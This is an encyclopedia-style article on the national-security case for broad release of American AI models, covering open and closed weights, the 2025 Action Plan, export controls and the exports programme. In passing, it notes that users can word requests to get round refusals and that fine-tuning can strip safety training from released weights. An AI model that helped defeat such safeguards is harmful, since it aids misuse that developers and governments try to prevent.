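# National-security arguments for broad release of American AI models

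## Kinds of release and the security dispute over them

The national-security case for broad release of American AI models is that the United States is safer when people at home and abroad use models made by American companies than when the world settles on Chinese ones. This argument became federal policy in July 2025 with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The same government also wants to keep its most sensitive technology away from rivals. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to stop anyone from exploiting it against the United States.

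How much those two aims conflict depends on what a company hands over when it releases a model. The models in question are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. A customer who uses the model through its developer's website has an account but not the weights.

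### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can offer, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the usual choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". The table below sorts the main arrangements by the features that matter to a government with rivals.

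| Kind of release | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Can the developer withdraw it? | What a rival state obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer | Nobody outside has access to lose | Nothing, unless it steals the weights |
| Approved partners | Selected companies, agencies or testers | The developer | Yes, partner by partner | Nothing directly; answers, if it gets into a partner's account |
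| Public paid service | Any customer the developer accepts | The developer, and customers within limits if it offers fine-tuning | Yes, for one user or for all | The model's answers, which it can use to train a model of its own (distillation) |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | No | The model itself, permanently |
| Weights, training code and data | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | No | The model and the recipe for making it |

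Withholding covers the top two rows. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public. A developer that starts by withholding a model and gradually widens access is making a staged release. Withholding keeps a model out of foreign hands only while its weights are secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, lists no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Someone who stole closed weights would also tend to get a stronger model than any available for download, and would not have to keep its safeguards.

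A developer that offers a model through a public service can enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke their access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The researcher Toby Shevlane named this structured access. The developer can also cut off every customer at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Day-to-day control is weaker than that episode suggests. Users find wordings that get round a model's refusals, and an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press points out that fine-tuning can strip the safety features from closed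 models too.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes under a licence that places few conditions on its users, and a fully open AI model would also include its training code and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's Llama models meet neither standard, because their licences are restrictive and Meta released the code for running them but not for training them. A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner, or cannot reach at all.

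Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using it or post it again. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware. Only those who own or can rent that hardware can run these models, but this limit does little to hold back a large state.

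### The case for withholding and the case for release

The American government set out much of the case for withholding models in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule issued that January. The rule relied on an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful cyberattacks, help with mass surveillance and lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that would give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice. A developer running such a model as a service can refuse requests for such help and close the user's account, but once the weights are public, a determined user can train the refusals away without the developer knowing.

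Rival militaries could benefit from a released model even if it gives no dangerous instructions. A foreign military that downloads a leading model saves the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop one, and can adapt it unobserved on its own computers. Release could also reduce the American lead. An August 2026 article in Just Security describes a decade of technology strategy based on staying ahead by controlling access to what makes leadership possible, above all advanced chips. On that view, a capability that only Americans have is a security asset, so publishing it would give up that advantage.

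The protection gained by withholding a model depends on what others can already get. Analysts call the danger that a release adds beyond existing models and tools its marginal risk. If an equally capable Chinese model is free to download, keeping an American one private prevents little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk, a point that advocates of release tend to pass over. Withholding a model that is only months ahead of freely available ones may also be worthwhile if defenders use that time.

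The case for release is that if American developers make their models widely available, foreign firms, governments and researchers will adopt them. Adopters would come to depend on the models, because they build products and habits around them that make it hard to switch, or would feel goodwill toward the United States for providing something useful. Either result would improve American security by providing leverage, influence over technical standards, or partners whose systems fit with American ones. Chinese models would also lose the users that American models gain. The Action Plan summarizes most of this argument in its claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits".

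Each link in the argument is a claim about how people behave, and any of them can fail while the others hold. A model may be available but unpopular, or popular but easy to replace. Dependence and goodwill can also conflict. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, writes in its annotated edition of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that foreign governments are already anxious about relying on American cloud companies and fear that Washington will use digital leverage as it has used trade. He expects partnerships that respect other countries' sovereignty to work better than dependence. If he is right, a government that uses other countries' dependence as leverage will lose their goodwill.

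Advocates also use "release" for two different policies, and arguments for one don't necessarily support the other. One is to sell access to closed models as widely as possible. This brings in revenue, lets the developer watch for misuse and lets Americans cut off access. That power gives them leverage, but it also frightens customers. According to a July 2026 essay in Lawfare, even the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers after the June 2026 shutdown to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The government had by then reversed its decision.

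The other policy is to publish weights, which reaches people whom a paid service does not, such as a ministry that will not send its files to a foreign company or a start-up that wants to retrain a model for one narrow job. Hedlin argues that the United States cannot beat Chinese open-weight models with closed models alone, because open weights are often cheaper and users can modify and host them themselves. But a government cannot threaten to switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer, so any dependence has to come from the products and services around it, such as cloud hosting, chips, tools and support contracts. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) attributes that strategy to China and summarizes it as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency", where the stack is everything needed to use AI, from chips to applications. An American version would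 need American firms to sell those layers, and users of the weights would not be obliged to buy from them.

Closed and open models also raise different security objections. A government that regrets the sale of a closed model can order it off the market. It cannot recall published weights, and a ban on further downloads may stop only people who obey the law; the Tech Policy Press article, which favours restricting dangerous open-weight models, quotes the reporter Tony Peng making this objection. Export licences also suit open models poorly, because developers would have to check who each user is. Just Security has published the argument that such checks would destroy the open access they were meant to regulate. Strong foreign sales of a closed American model are therefore not a reason to publish its weights, and the spread of free Chinese models does not show that selling closed American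 models more widely would displace them.

### The dispute before July 2025

The account below is historical. The main rule it discusses is no longer in force, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones that started the dispute.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained little that dealt directly with open models. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, it mainly affected them by making every model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, open or not, a candidate for testing before release. Biden did use the order to ask the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, took 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

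NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) recommended against restricting open weights for now. The agency credited them with bringing smaller players into AI research, reducing the control of a few large developers, and letting users keep their data private. It assessed the marginal risks of open weights and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, partly by tracking how long the capabilities of leading closed models took to appear in open ones, and stay ready to limit access. NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

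By then, Meta's Llama was the main American example in the dispute. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built ChatBIT, a tool for potential military use, on a Llama model. Dawn (2024) carried the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's licence forbade military applications, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* noted, but the prohibition had no practical effect. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, records that Meta changed its policy that same month to allow American government agencies to use the models.

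ChatBIT is weaker evidence against open release than critics made it out to be. The Ghanaian Times' reprint of the Reuters story identifies its base as Llama 2 13B, an early model with 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). NTIA did not count models with fewer than ten billion as "dual-use," and this one was not far above that line. The published paper about the chatbot shows that Chinese military researchers will use American weights when they can get them, but not whether the weights gave them anything they could not have built or found elsewhere. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that anyone could keep China out, given how closely the two countries' best AI scientists worked together: "I don't see how you can," he told Reuters, in the text that Pakistan Today ran.

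In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out. The weights control applied only to certain advanced closed models, so published weights were exempt. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule also exempted any model trained with less computation than the most advanced model already published. Each larger open release would therefore have exempted the closed models trained with less computation.

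That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The Llama dispute had been about American weights helping China, but R1 raised the fear that Americans and their allies would build on Chinese weights. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that American start-ups were soon doing so, to the discomfort of officials. By July 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS judged that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and usage.

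The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued mainly that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while denying it to adversaries.

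Legally, this was only a decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported that Commerce repealed it in an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026, which also tightened controls on advanced chips. The repeal came almost sixteen months after the Action Plan.

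## What the July 2025 AI Action Plan says about open models and exports

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy database entry that includes the full text, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to companies. Support for open models comes under the first pillar and the argument for exports under the third. The plan never links the two, though advocates of broad release often do.

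### Why the administration supports open models

The administration gives three practical reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on the provider of a closed model. Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments, although most open-weight releases do not include the training data.

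Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called these reasons "quite sensible". He had a stake in the matter because he had helped write a submission to the White House from the research institute Ai2 and was promoting an effort to build an "American DeepSeek". He also noted, as the plan did not, that start-ups modifying open models were mostly using Qwen, a family of Chinese models from Alibaba. Larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models.

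The AI Action Plan gives its security reason for open models in three sentences. It says that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could become global standards" in academic research and some areas of business. The claim is cautious because it covers only some fields, and the section doesn't mention China or explain how a standard would make Americans safer.

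Commentators made bolder claims than the plan did. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called open models "national security imperatives" in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). In FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025), the policy analyst Daniel Castro argued that open models would speed up the adoption of American tools and standards abroad, which would let the United States help shape global norms instead of having others dictate them.

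Open models appeal to start-ups, and can appeal to foreign governments, because they avoid dependence on a supplier. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), used that appeal at a 2025 meeting of Asian and Pacific governments. According to the Wilson Center, he linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and customization. But Washington gains little leverage over a government that chooses American open models for those reasons.

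### Five recommendations and no budget

The plan leaves the decision "whether and how to release" a model "fundamentally up to the developer", and this applies to closed models as well as open ones. The government's job is to create "a supportive environment for open models". The section recommends five actions:

1. Improve the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can get large amounts of it.
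2. Work with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot project of the National Science Foundation.
3. Lay the foundations for running NAIRR over the long term and for more researchers and educators.
4. Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, led by OSTP, to guide federal research spending.
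5. Have NTIA, the Commerce agency that studied open weights under Biden, bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The first item responds to the way cloud companies sell computing power. According to Interconnects, a start-up that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit to two or three years. The administration proposes markets like those for commodities, where buyers could pay the going price for immediate use (a spot market) or agree now on a price for later use (a forward market). A laboratory could then buy a large block of computing for the few weeks or months it takes to train a model.

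Only the NTIA item is about open models. The other four would help anyone who does AI research, including people who keep their results private. None of the five directs an agency to train or publish a model, or sets aside money for doing so, although the plan does direct agencies to invest in other specific things, such as automated laboratories. FedScoop pointed out that the plan also does not encourage the government to use open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that federal purchasing could give open-source technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place for such a rule, since proprietary software suits plenty of government work.

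R Street's analysis described the government as a facilitator and approved of developers keeping the right to decide how open their models should be. Lambert also welcomed the plan, writing that it favoured more investment in open models "for the right reasons". He thought it would be useful mainly as a signal to companies and the rest of the government, because the executive branch has few ways to hand out money or make rules by itself.

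Lambert's main practical worry was how the government would distribute computing power. Training a leading model takes a great deal of it in one place. NAIRR gives small amounts to many researchers, which he considered crucial for science but no help with "the problem of building great open models". If officials spread a large pool of computing across every university, no single group would get enough to train a competitive model.

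Leaving release to developers also makes the supply of American open models depend on what those companies want. Lambert thought few existed because releasing them brought little business value. The companies have since divided over open models. The Wilson Center describes Anthropic as an ardent opponent of open-source AI, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models inherently unsafe. Nvidia, which sells the chips that many people use to run such models, led other American companies in forming the Open Secure AI Alliance in response. A policy of deferring to developers gives officials no way to choose between these positions.

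### The export argument

Under the plan's third pillar, the administration proposes to offer the whole American AI stack, including models and standards as well as chips, to every country that joins an American-led alliance. It argues that failing to meet these countries' demand would be "an unforced error" that drives them to America's rivals. Supplying them would keep American allies from becoming dependent on those rivals' technology. The plan's one recommendation here, which became the basis of an export programme, is that the Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages and that other agencies help arrange deals that meet American security requirements.

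This argument assumes that a country refused American AI will turn to China, when it could also build its own or do without. It also assumes that China can offer something good enough to switch to. The plan's export section offers no evidence for either assumption. *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, objected that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China must serve "top to toe". It noted that the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil had already made "big commitments and small moves" to reduce their dependence on both.

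However, Chatham House's own figures partly support the administration. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", together with a more ambitious French programme, might supply 2 per cent of the world's computing power once they opened in 2027. Few countries could build a complete stack on that scale, but many could mix suppliers, for example by running one country's open-weight model on another's chips. The plan's warning about countries turning to rivals does not consider that option.

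The "unforced error" in the plan is a failure to sell at all, so avoiding it does not require the United States to sell its newest model as soon as it is ready. A country that can buy last year's American model may still prefer it to the best Chinese one, and would then have no reason to turn to China. How long a delay customers would accept depends on how close Chinese models are to American ones, which the plan does not discuss.

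The plan's support for open models was more welcome abroad than its export offer. Chatham House called the support a surprise, but it overstated the novelty. It wrote that American companies had until then kept their technology closed, which ignores Meta's Llama. It saw an opportunity for countries such as Britain to build their own products on American open models without upsetting their closest ally. It thought the export packages looked more like an attempt to repeat the dominance of Microsoft Office, with American AI as both "the foundation and the garden walls" of the digital economy. It expected many governments to give in to pressure to make deals with the dominant American providers.

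The administration also wants members of the proposed alliance to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling adversaries what Americans refuse to sell. It suggests responding to backfilling with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This threat is consistent with the export offer, but it gives cautious customers another reason to fear American leverage.

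### The passages that limit release

The third pillar opens with two aims, to turn the United States' lead in AI into a lasting alliance and to stop its adversaries from "free-riding" on what Americans have invented and paid for. The second aim is very hard to meet once a model's weights are published, as ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama, had shown the year before.

The plan's specific recommendations suggest that officials were thinking mostly about hardware. They include checking the location of advanced chips, watching for chips diverted through third countries, and controlling the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. None proposes a control on published weights, but the plan's wording in AGORA could allow one. The plan calls for "strong export controls on sensitive technologies" without defining "sensitive", and for joint controls with other countries on "the AI tech stack",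 which it defines to include models.

The AI Action Plan comes closest to acknowledging that release can harm security in its section on protecting AI innovations, which says government and industry must "appropriately balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns". The section's only recommendation is narrower. It says defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies should help developers protect their work from hackers, disloyal employees and other threats. This would keep a model secret until its developer decided what to do with it, but would not prevent the developer from publishing the weights.

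The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon create new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate these models, and to examine Chinese models as well. The administration reasons that American models are ahead, so the dangers found in them are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Publishing a model's weights would give adversaries the model immediately. But the plan sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, and it gives CAISI no power to delay a release.

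For most models, these passages limit the support for release without contradicting it. Nobody needs to protect a small model well behind the frontier. A company that sells a frontier model as a service can serve all of the plan's aims by letting CAISI test it, guarding the weights and selling access to allies. A conflict arises when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The plan then tells officials both to respect the developer's choice and to stop adversaries from benefiting, and it does not say which comes first or who decides.

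The plan's promise to developers gave them little protection in 2026. By the plan's first anniversary, the Commerce Department had imposed its licence requirement on two of Anthropic's closed models. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered from" the plan and was causing uncertainty in the market. The licence requirement does fit badly with the sentence that leaves release to developers, but officials could also find support in the plan's call for strong export controls.

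### What had happened to the open-model recommendations by late 2026

The Wilson Center checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence on 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine more, and the center could not verify the remaining 33. The record was strongest on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker on those that needed money, construction or agreement with others.

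Of the five open-model recommendations, the two on NAIRR had the most progress to report. The National Science Foundation reported that NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, using resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The pilot was already running when the plan came out, so these totals don't measure how much the plan added. They also fit Lambert's description of NAIRR as a programme that gives a little to many people, and they don't include the number of open models it produced.

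The federal government had not created a spot or forward market for computing power. Private finance had moved towards one in August 2026, when Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms that would treat computing infrastructure as an asset for investors. The platforms might eventually lower prices for start-ups by making data centres cheaper to finance, but they would not let a university buy a month of computing.

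OSTP does not appear to have published the new research and development plan by early December 2026. R Street had expected the plan to be central to achieving the Action Plan's goals. OSTP did keep issuing its yearly memos on research budgets. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the September 2025 memo listed AI and quantum computing as the top priorities. That memo, however, covered only one budget year.

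There is also no sign that NTIA held its meetings on open models for smaller businesses, which the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* had highlighted in July 2025 for its members to watch. NTIA did hold a session in March 2026 that it described as aligned with the plan, but the subject was AI in telecommunications networks, according to NTIA's *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session* (2026). GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026) listed the most significant federal programmes launched since the plan, including an AI platform for the military and faster permits for data centres, and none was specifically for open models. Of the five recommendations, the only one specifically about open models therefore seems to have produced nothing.

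In August 2026 the administration updated its list of technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that the 24-page document included cryptocurrency technology and brain-computer interfaces but did not mention open weights or open-source software. The document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), lists 14 areas, not the 15 Stan counted. One is AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields include "foundation models", the large general-purpose models at issue here.

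The omission is only weak evidence that the administration had lost interest. The list groups technologies by function, not by how companies release them, so it does not mention closed models either. The subfields are "not meant to be comprehensive", and OSTP and the National Security Council still have to coordinate more detailed plans for each area, which could cover open weights.

The rest of the strategy, like the Action Plan, calls for the United States to shape technical standards, but through American participation in international standards bodies. It does not repeat the idea that open models could become standards through use. One of the strategy's four pillars is protecting American technology from foreign "theft, diversion, and exploitation", but the strategy does not discuss what that means for technology that American companies give away.

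It was just as unclear that month whether the administration's voluntary scheme for testing models before release would cover open models. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models.

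Supporters of open models were still seeking policy support more than a year after the plan came out. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement from a university-led group, the Open Forum for AI, that the country needed more "focus, investment, and collaboration" on open models and an approach that "moves beyond the status quo". In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a more defensive request, urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and arguing that companies across the economy benefited from their lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

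## How foreign adoption is supposed to produce security

The Action Plan's export argument depends on foreign customers staying with American AI after they choose it. Suppose a health ministry uses an American model to sort patients' letters. Its programmers connect the model to the ministry's records and write instructions for it, its staff learn which answers to double-check, and its security office approves the whole system. Two years later, moving to a different model would mean redoing much of that work. The money, time and lost work involved in the move are the ministry's switching cost. Advocates of exports expect this cost to keep the ministry as a customer and thereby make the United States safer.

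| Step in the argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A foreign firm or ministry adopts an American model | The model is available there, affordable and good enough for the job and the local language |
| It builds tools and skills around the model | Much of that work would be useless with another model |
| Leaving becomes expensive | The cost of moving is greater than what a cheaper or better rival would save |
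| American companies earn revenue | The customer pays for the model or for something sold with it, and the companies spend the money on staying ahead |
| The United States gains influence | The customer looks to American companies for tools and advice, and those companies want what Washington wants |
| Washington gains leverage | It can order a company to cut the customer off, and the customer cannot find a replacement quickly |
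| A Chinese supplier loses the customer | The customer would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model, and does not simply use both |

### How strongly adoption binds a customer

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes one of the fullest versions of the case in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It argues that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and users will win the AI race. It points to Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI partly because of CUDA, the proprietary software that programmers use to run code on them. Developers prefer CUDA, so toolmakers write for it, and their tools attract more developers. The institute expects American AI as a whole to benefit from a similar network effect.

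Models are easier to replace than CUDA. Programs call CUDA's functions directly and often need rewriting before they run on another company's chips. Most applications send a model text and read the text it returns. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can move a simple application to it by changing an address, an access key and the name of the model. The programmer still has to check that the new model works with the old instructions.

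Two of the institute's other examples have a similar weakness. LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for building AI agents, uses OpenAI's service by default but also works with competitors' models, including Chinese ones. PyTorch, the most popular programming library for machine learning, relies heavily on CUDA, which favours Nvidia's chips. Chinese models run on those chips too, so PyTorch is better evidence that customers depend on American hardware than on American models.

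The institute also worries about defaults that favour China. In 2025 Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones, and the institute concludes that over 40 per cent of African smartphone users now "default" to Chinese AI. That figure seems to be Transsion's market share, not a count of people who use the models. Defaults matter because many people never change them, but the owner of a Transsion phone can install ChatGPT in a few minutes.

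Some developers readily switch models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to Lawfare. Other suppliers had won these developers first but did not keep them. OpenRouter's users chose a tool that makes switching easy, however, so they are a poor guide to how hospitals or banks would behave.

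The revenue step is well supported in chips. The America First Policy Institute notes that the United States accounts for about 19 per cent of world demand for semiconductors, while its companies hold about half of the market and make roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad. More than three-quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms also log on from other countries, according to Michael Kratsios's *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But many of them pay nothing, and someone who only chats with a model can leave by opening another website.

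### When switching pays

Customers are more likely to stay with a model if switching would take a long time to pay for itself. If switching has a one-off cost of C and then saves the customer S a month, it pays for itself after C/S months.

Suppose an online retailer uses an American model to summarise customers' emails. Switching to a cheaper model takes a programmer a few weeks, so the switching cost C is $20,000. The switch saves $5,000 a month, so the retailer recovers the cost in 20,000/5,000 = 4 months. The American supplier can therefore keep the retailer's business only by staying competitive.

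A welfare ministry has trained a model on its own case files, connected it to a dozen databases and taken it through legal and security reviews. Switching to a cheaper model would cost $3 million and save $50,000 a month, so the ministry would need five years to recover the cost. It will probably stay with its current model, because nobody can be confident that the cheaper one will still be the better choice by then.

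The ministry's position depends on both the price gap and how much it has customised. If a cheaper rival raised S to $200,000, switching would pay for itself in 15 months. C could also fall if AI tools did more of the rewriting and testing of software. Some of the ministry's work would carry over, because it owns the case files and test questions and can use them to adapt the next model.

Switching costs also protect a Chinese supplier if it arrives first. A ministry that has spent $3 million fitting a Qwen model to its work has the same reason to stay with Qwen. This is the best argument for hurrying American exports, though it applies mainly to governments and large companies that are building customised systems now. A retailer that isn't customising a model could still choose an American one next year.

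### The comparison with Huawei

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that compares Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers. The House intelligence committee had warned in 2012 that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The committees see the same pattern starting with open-weight models.

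Their concern is Chinese technology inside the United States, the reverse of the export argument. But if cheap Chinese models can lock in American companies, cheap American models should be able to lock in foreign ones, so comparing the two arguments is a fair test of both.

AI models spread in much the same way as Huawei's equipment. Buyers with small budgets choose them because they are inexpensive and work well enough, then build other products on them. State support helps in both cases. The committees report that state investment funds and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Losing some customers to American companies might not put these developers out of business. The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the strategy as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

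Replacing a model is much less work than replacing telecom equipment. To replace its radios, a phone company has to buy new ones and send a crew up every tower. A company can install a new model alongside the old one, compare their answers for a few weeks and then switch over everywhere. The committees themselves write that removing Huawei-style equipment "takes years", while replacing models and their derivatives "can take months of work". Months can still be too long for a bank or a power company, but the lock-in is weaker than with telecom equipment.

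Model developers also have less leverage over their users than makers of network equipment do. Network equipment needs spare parts and software updates, which usually come from the manufacturer, but a company that has downloaded a model's weights can run them for years without contacting the developer. The committees rightly point out that people can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from, which makes it harder to find than a radio. That is a serious problem for anyone worried about hidden flaws, but it gives the developer no leverage, since it can't find those copies to withdraw them.

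The developer can withhold the next version. According to the committees, new licences now require some big companies that use Chinese models to make individual deals with the developers, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' use of China's strongest models. A company can keep using an older model it already has, but it may fall behind competitors with newer ones. An American developer of open models would have the same limited influence over its users, and would lose it as soon as another developer released a comparable model.

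In the Huawei case, Washington got much of the security benefit it wanted without the revenue, two gains that advocates of exports tend to conflate. When governments barred Huawei from their networks, most of the replacement radio equipment came from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, none of them American. By the same reasoning, a country that chose a French or Korean AI model over a Chinese one would serve the American security aim without buying anything from an American developer.

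### Executive Order 14320 and the exports programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, as the order is titled, sets out to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by helping American companies sell abroad. It created the American AI Exports Program in the Commerce Department. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which have to cover five layers:

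1. Hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for models to use.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Measures to keep those models and systems secure.
5. Applications for particular jobs, for instance in healthcare, education or farming.

American companies could already sell all of these separately. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports Kratsios's reason for bundling them. He said that foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, often struggle to make sense of what the American industry offers, while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey packages. IAPS saw another advantage, since a country that buys chips together with American models is less likely to run Chinese models on them. It also noticed a conflict with the administration's hope that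 allies will build on American technology, because if a package runs from chips to applications, "there's not much left to build on".

The Commerce Department's first call for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. A pre-set consortium is a standing team of companies with a complete package to sell. An American "anchor member" leads the consortium and submits its application. The application describes the package, the countries or regions it is for, the foreign competition there and the help the consortium wants from the government. It must also explain how the package serves the national interest, but it doesn't have to name a buyer. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if American manufacturing accounts for at least 51 per cent of the value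 of its hardware.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of any company whose closed model goes into a package. An open-weight model can come from a foreign developer, as long as an American-controlled company installs it, fine-tunes it, secures it and supports it. Open-weight models from China and other "countries of concern" are ineligible no matter who installs them. So for open models, the department cares less about who made the weights than about keeping Chinese ones out and having American companies sell the services around them.

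In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the models in a package for its own country. The Commerce Department calls such companies National Champion Enterprises. This arrangement gives a government that wants its own AI industry a reason to take part, but American companies lose some sales.

The Commerce Department puts each package it approves on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. It may also introduce the consortium behind the package to foreign governments, give its export licence applications priority and refer it to federal lenders. The department guarantees none of this help, and a consortium on the menu can still fail to get a licence or a loan.

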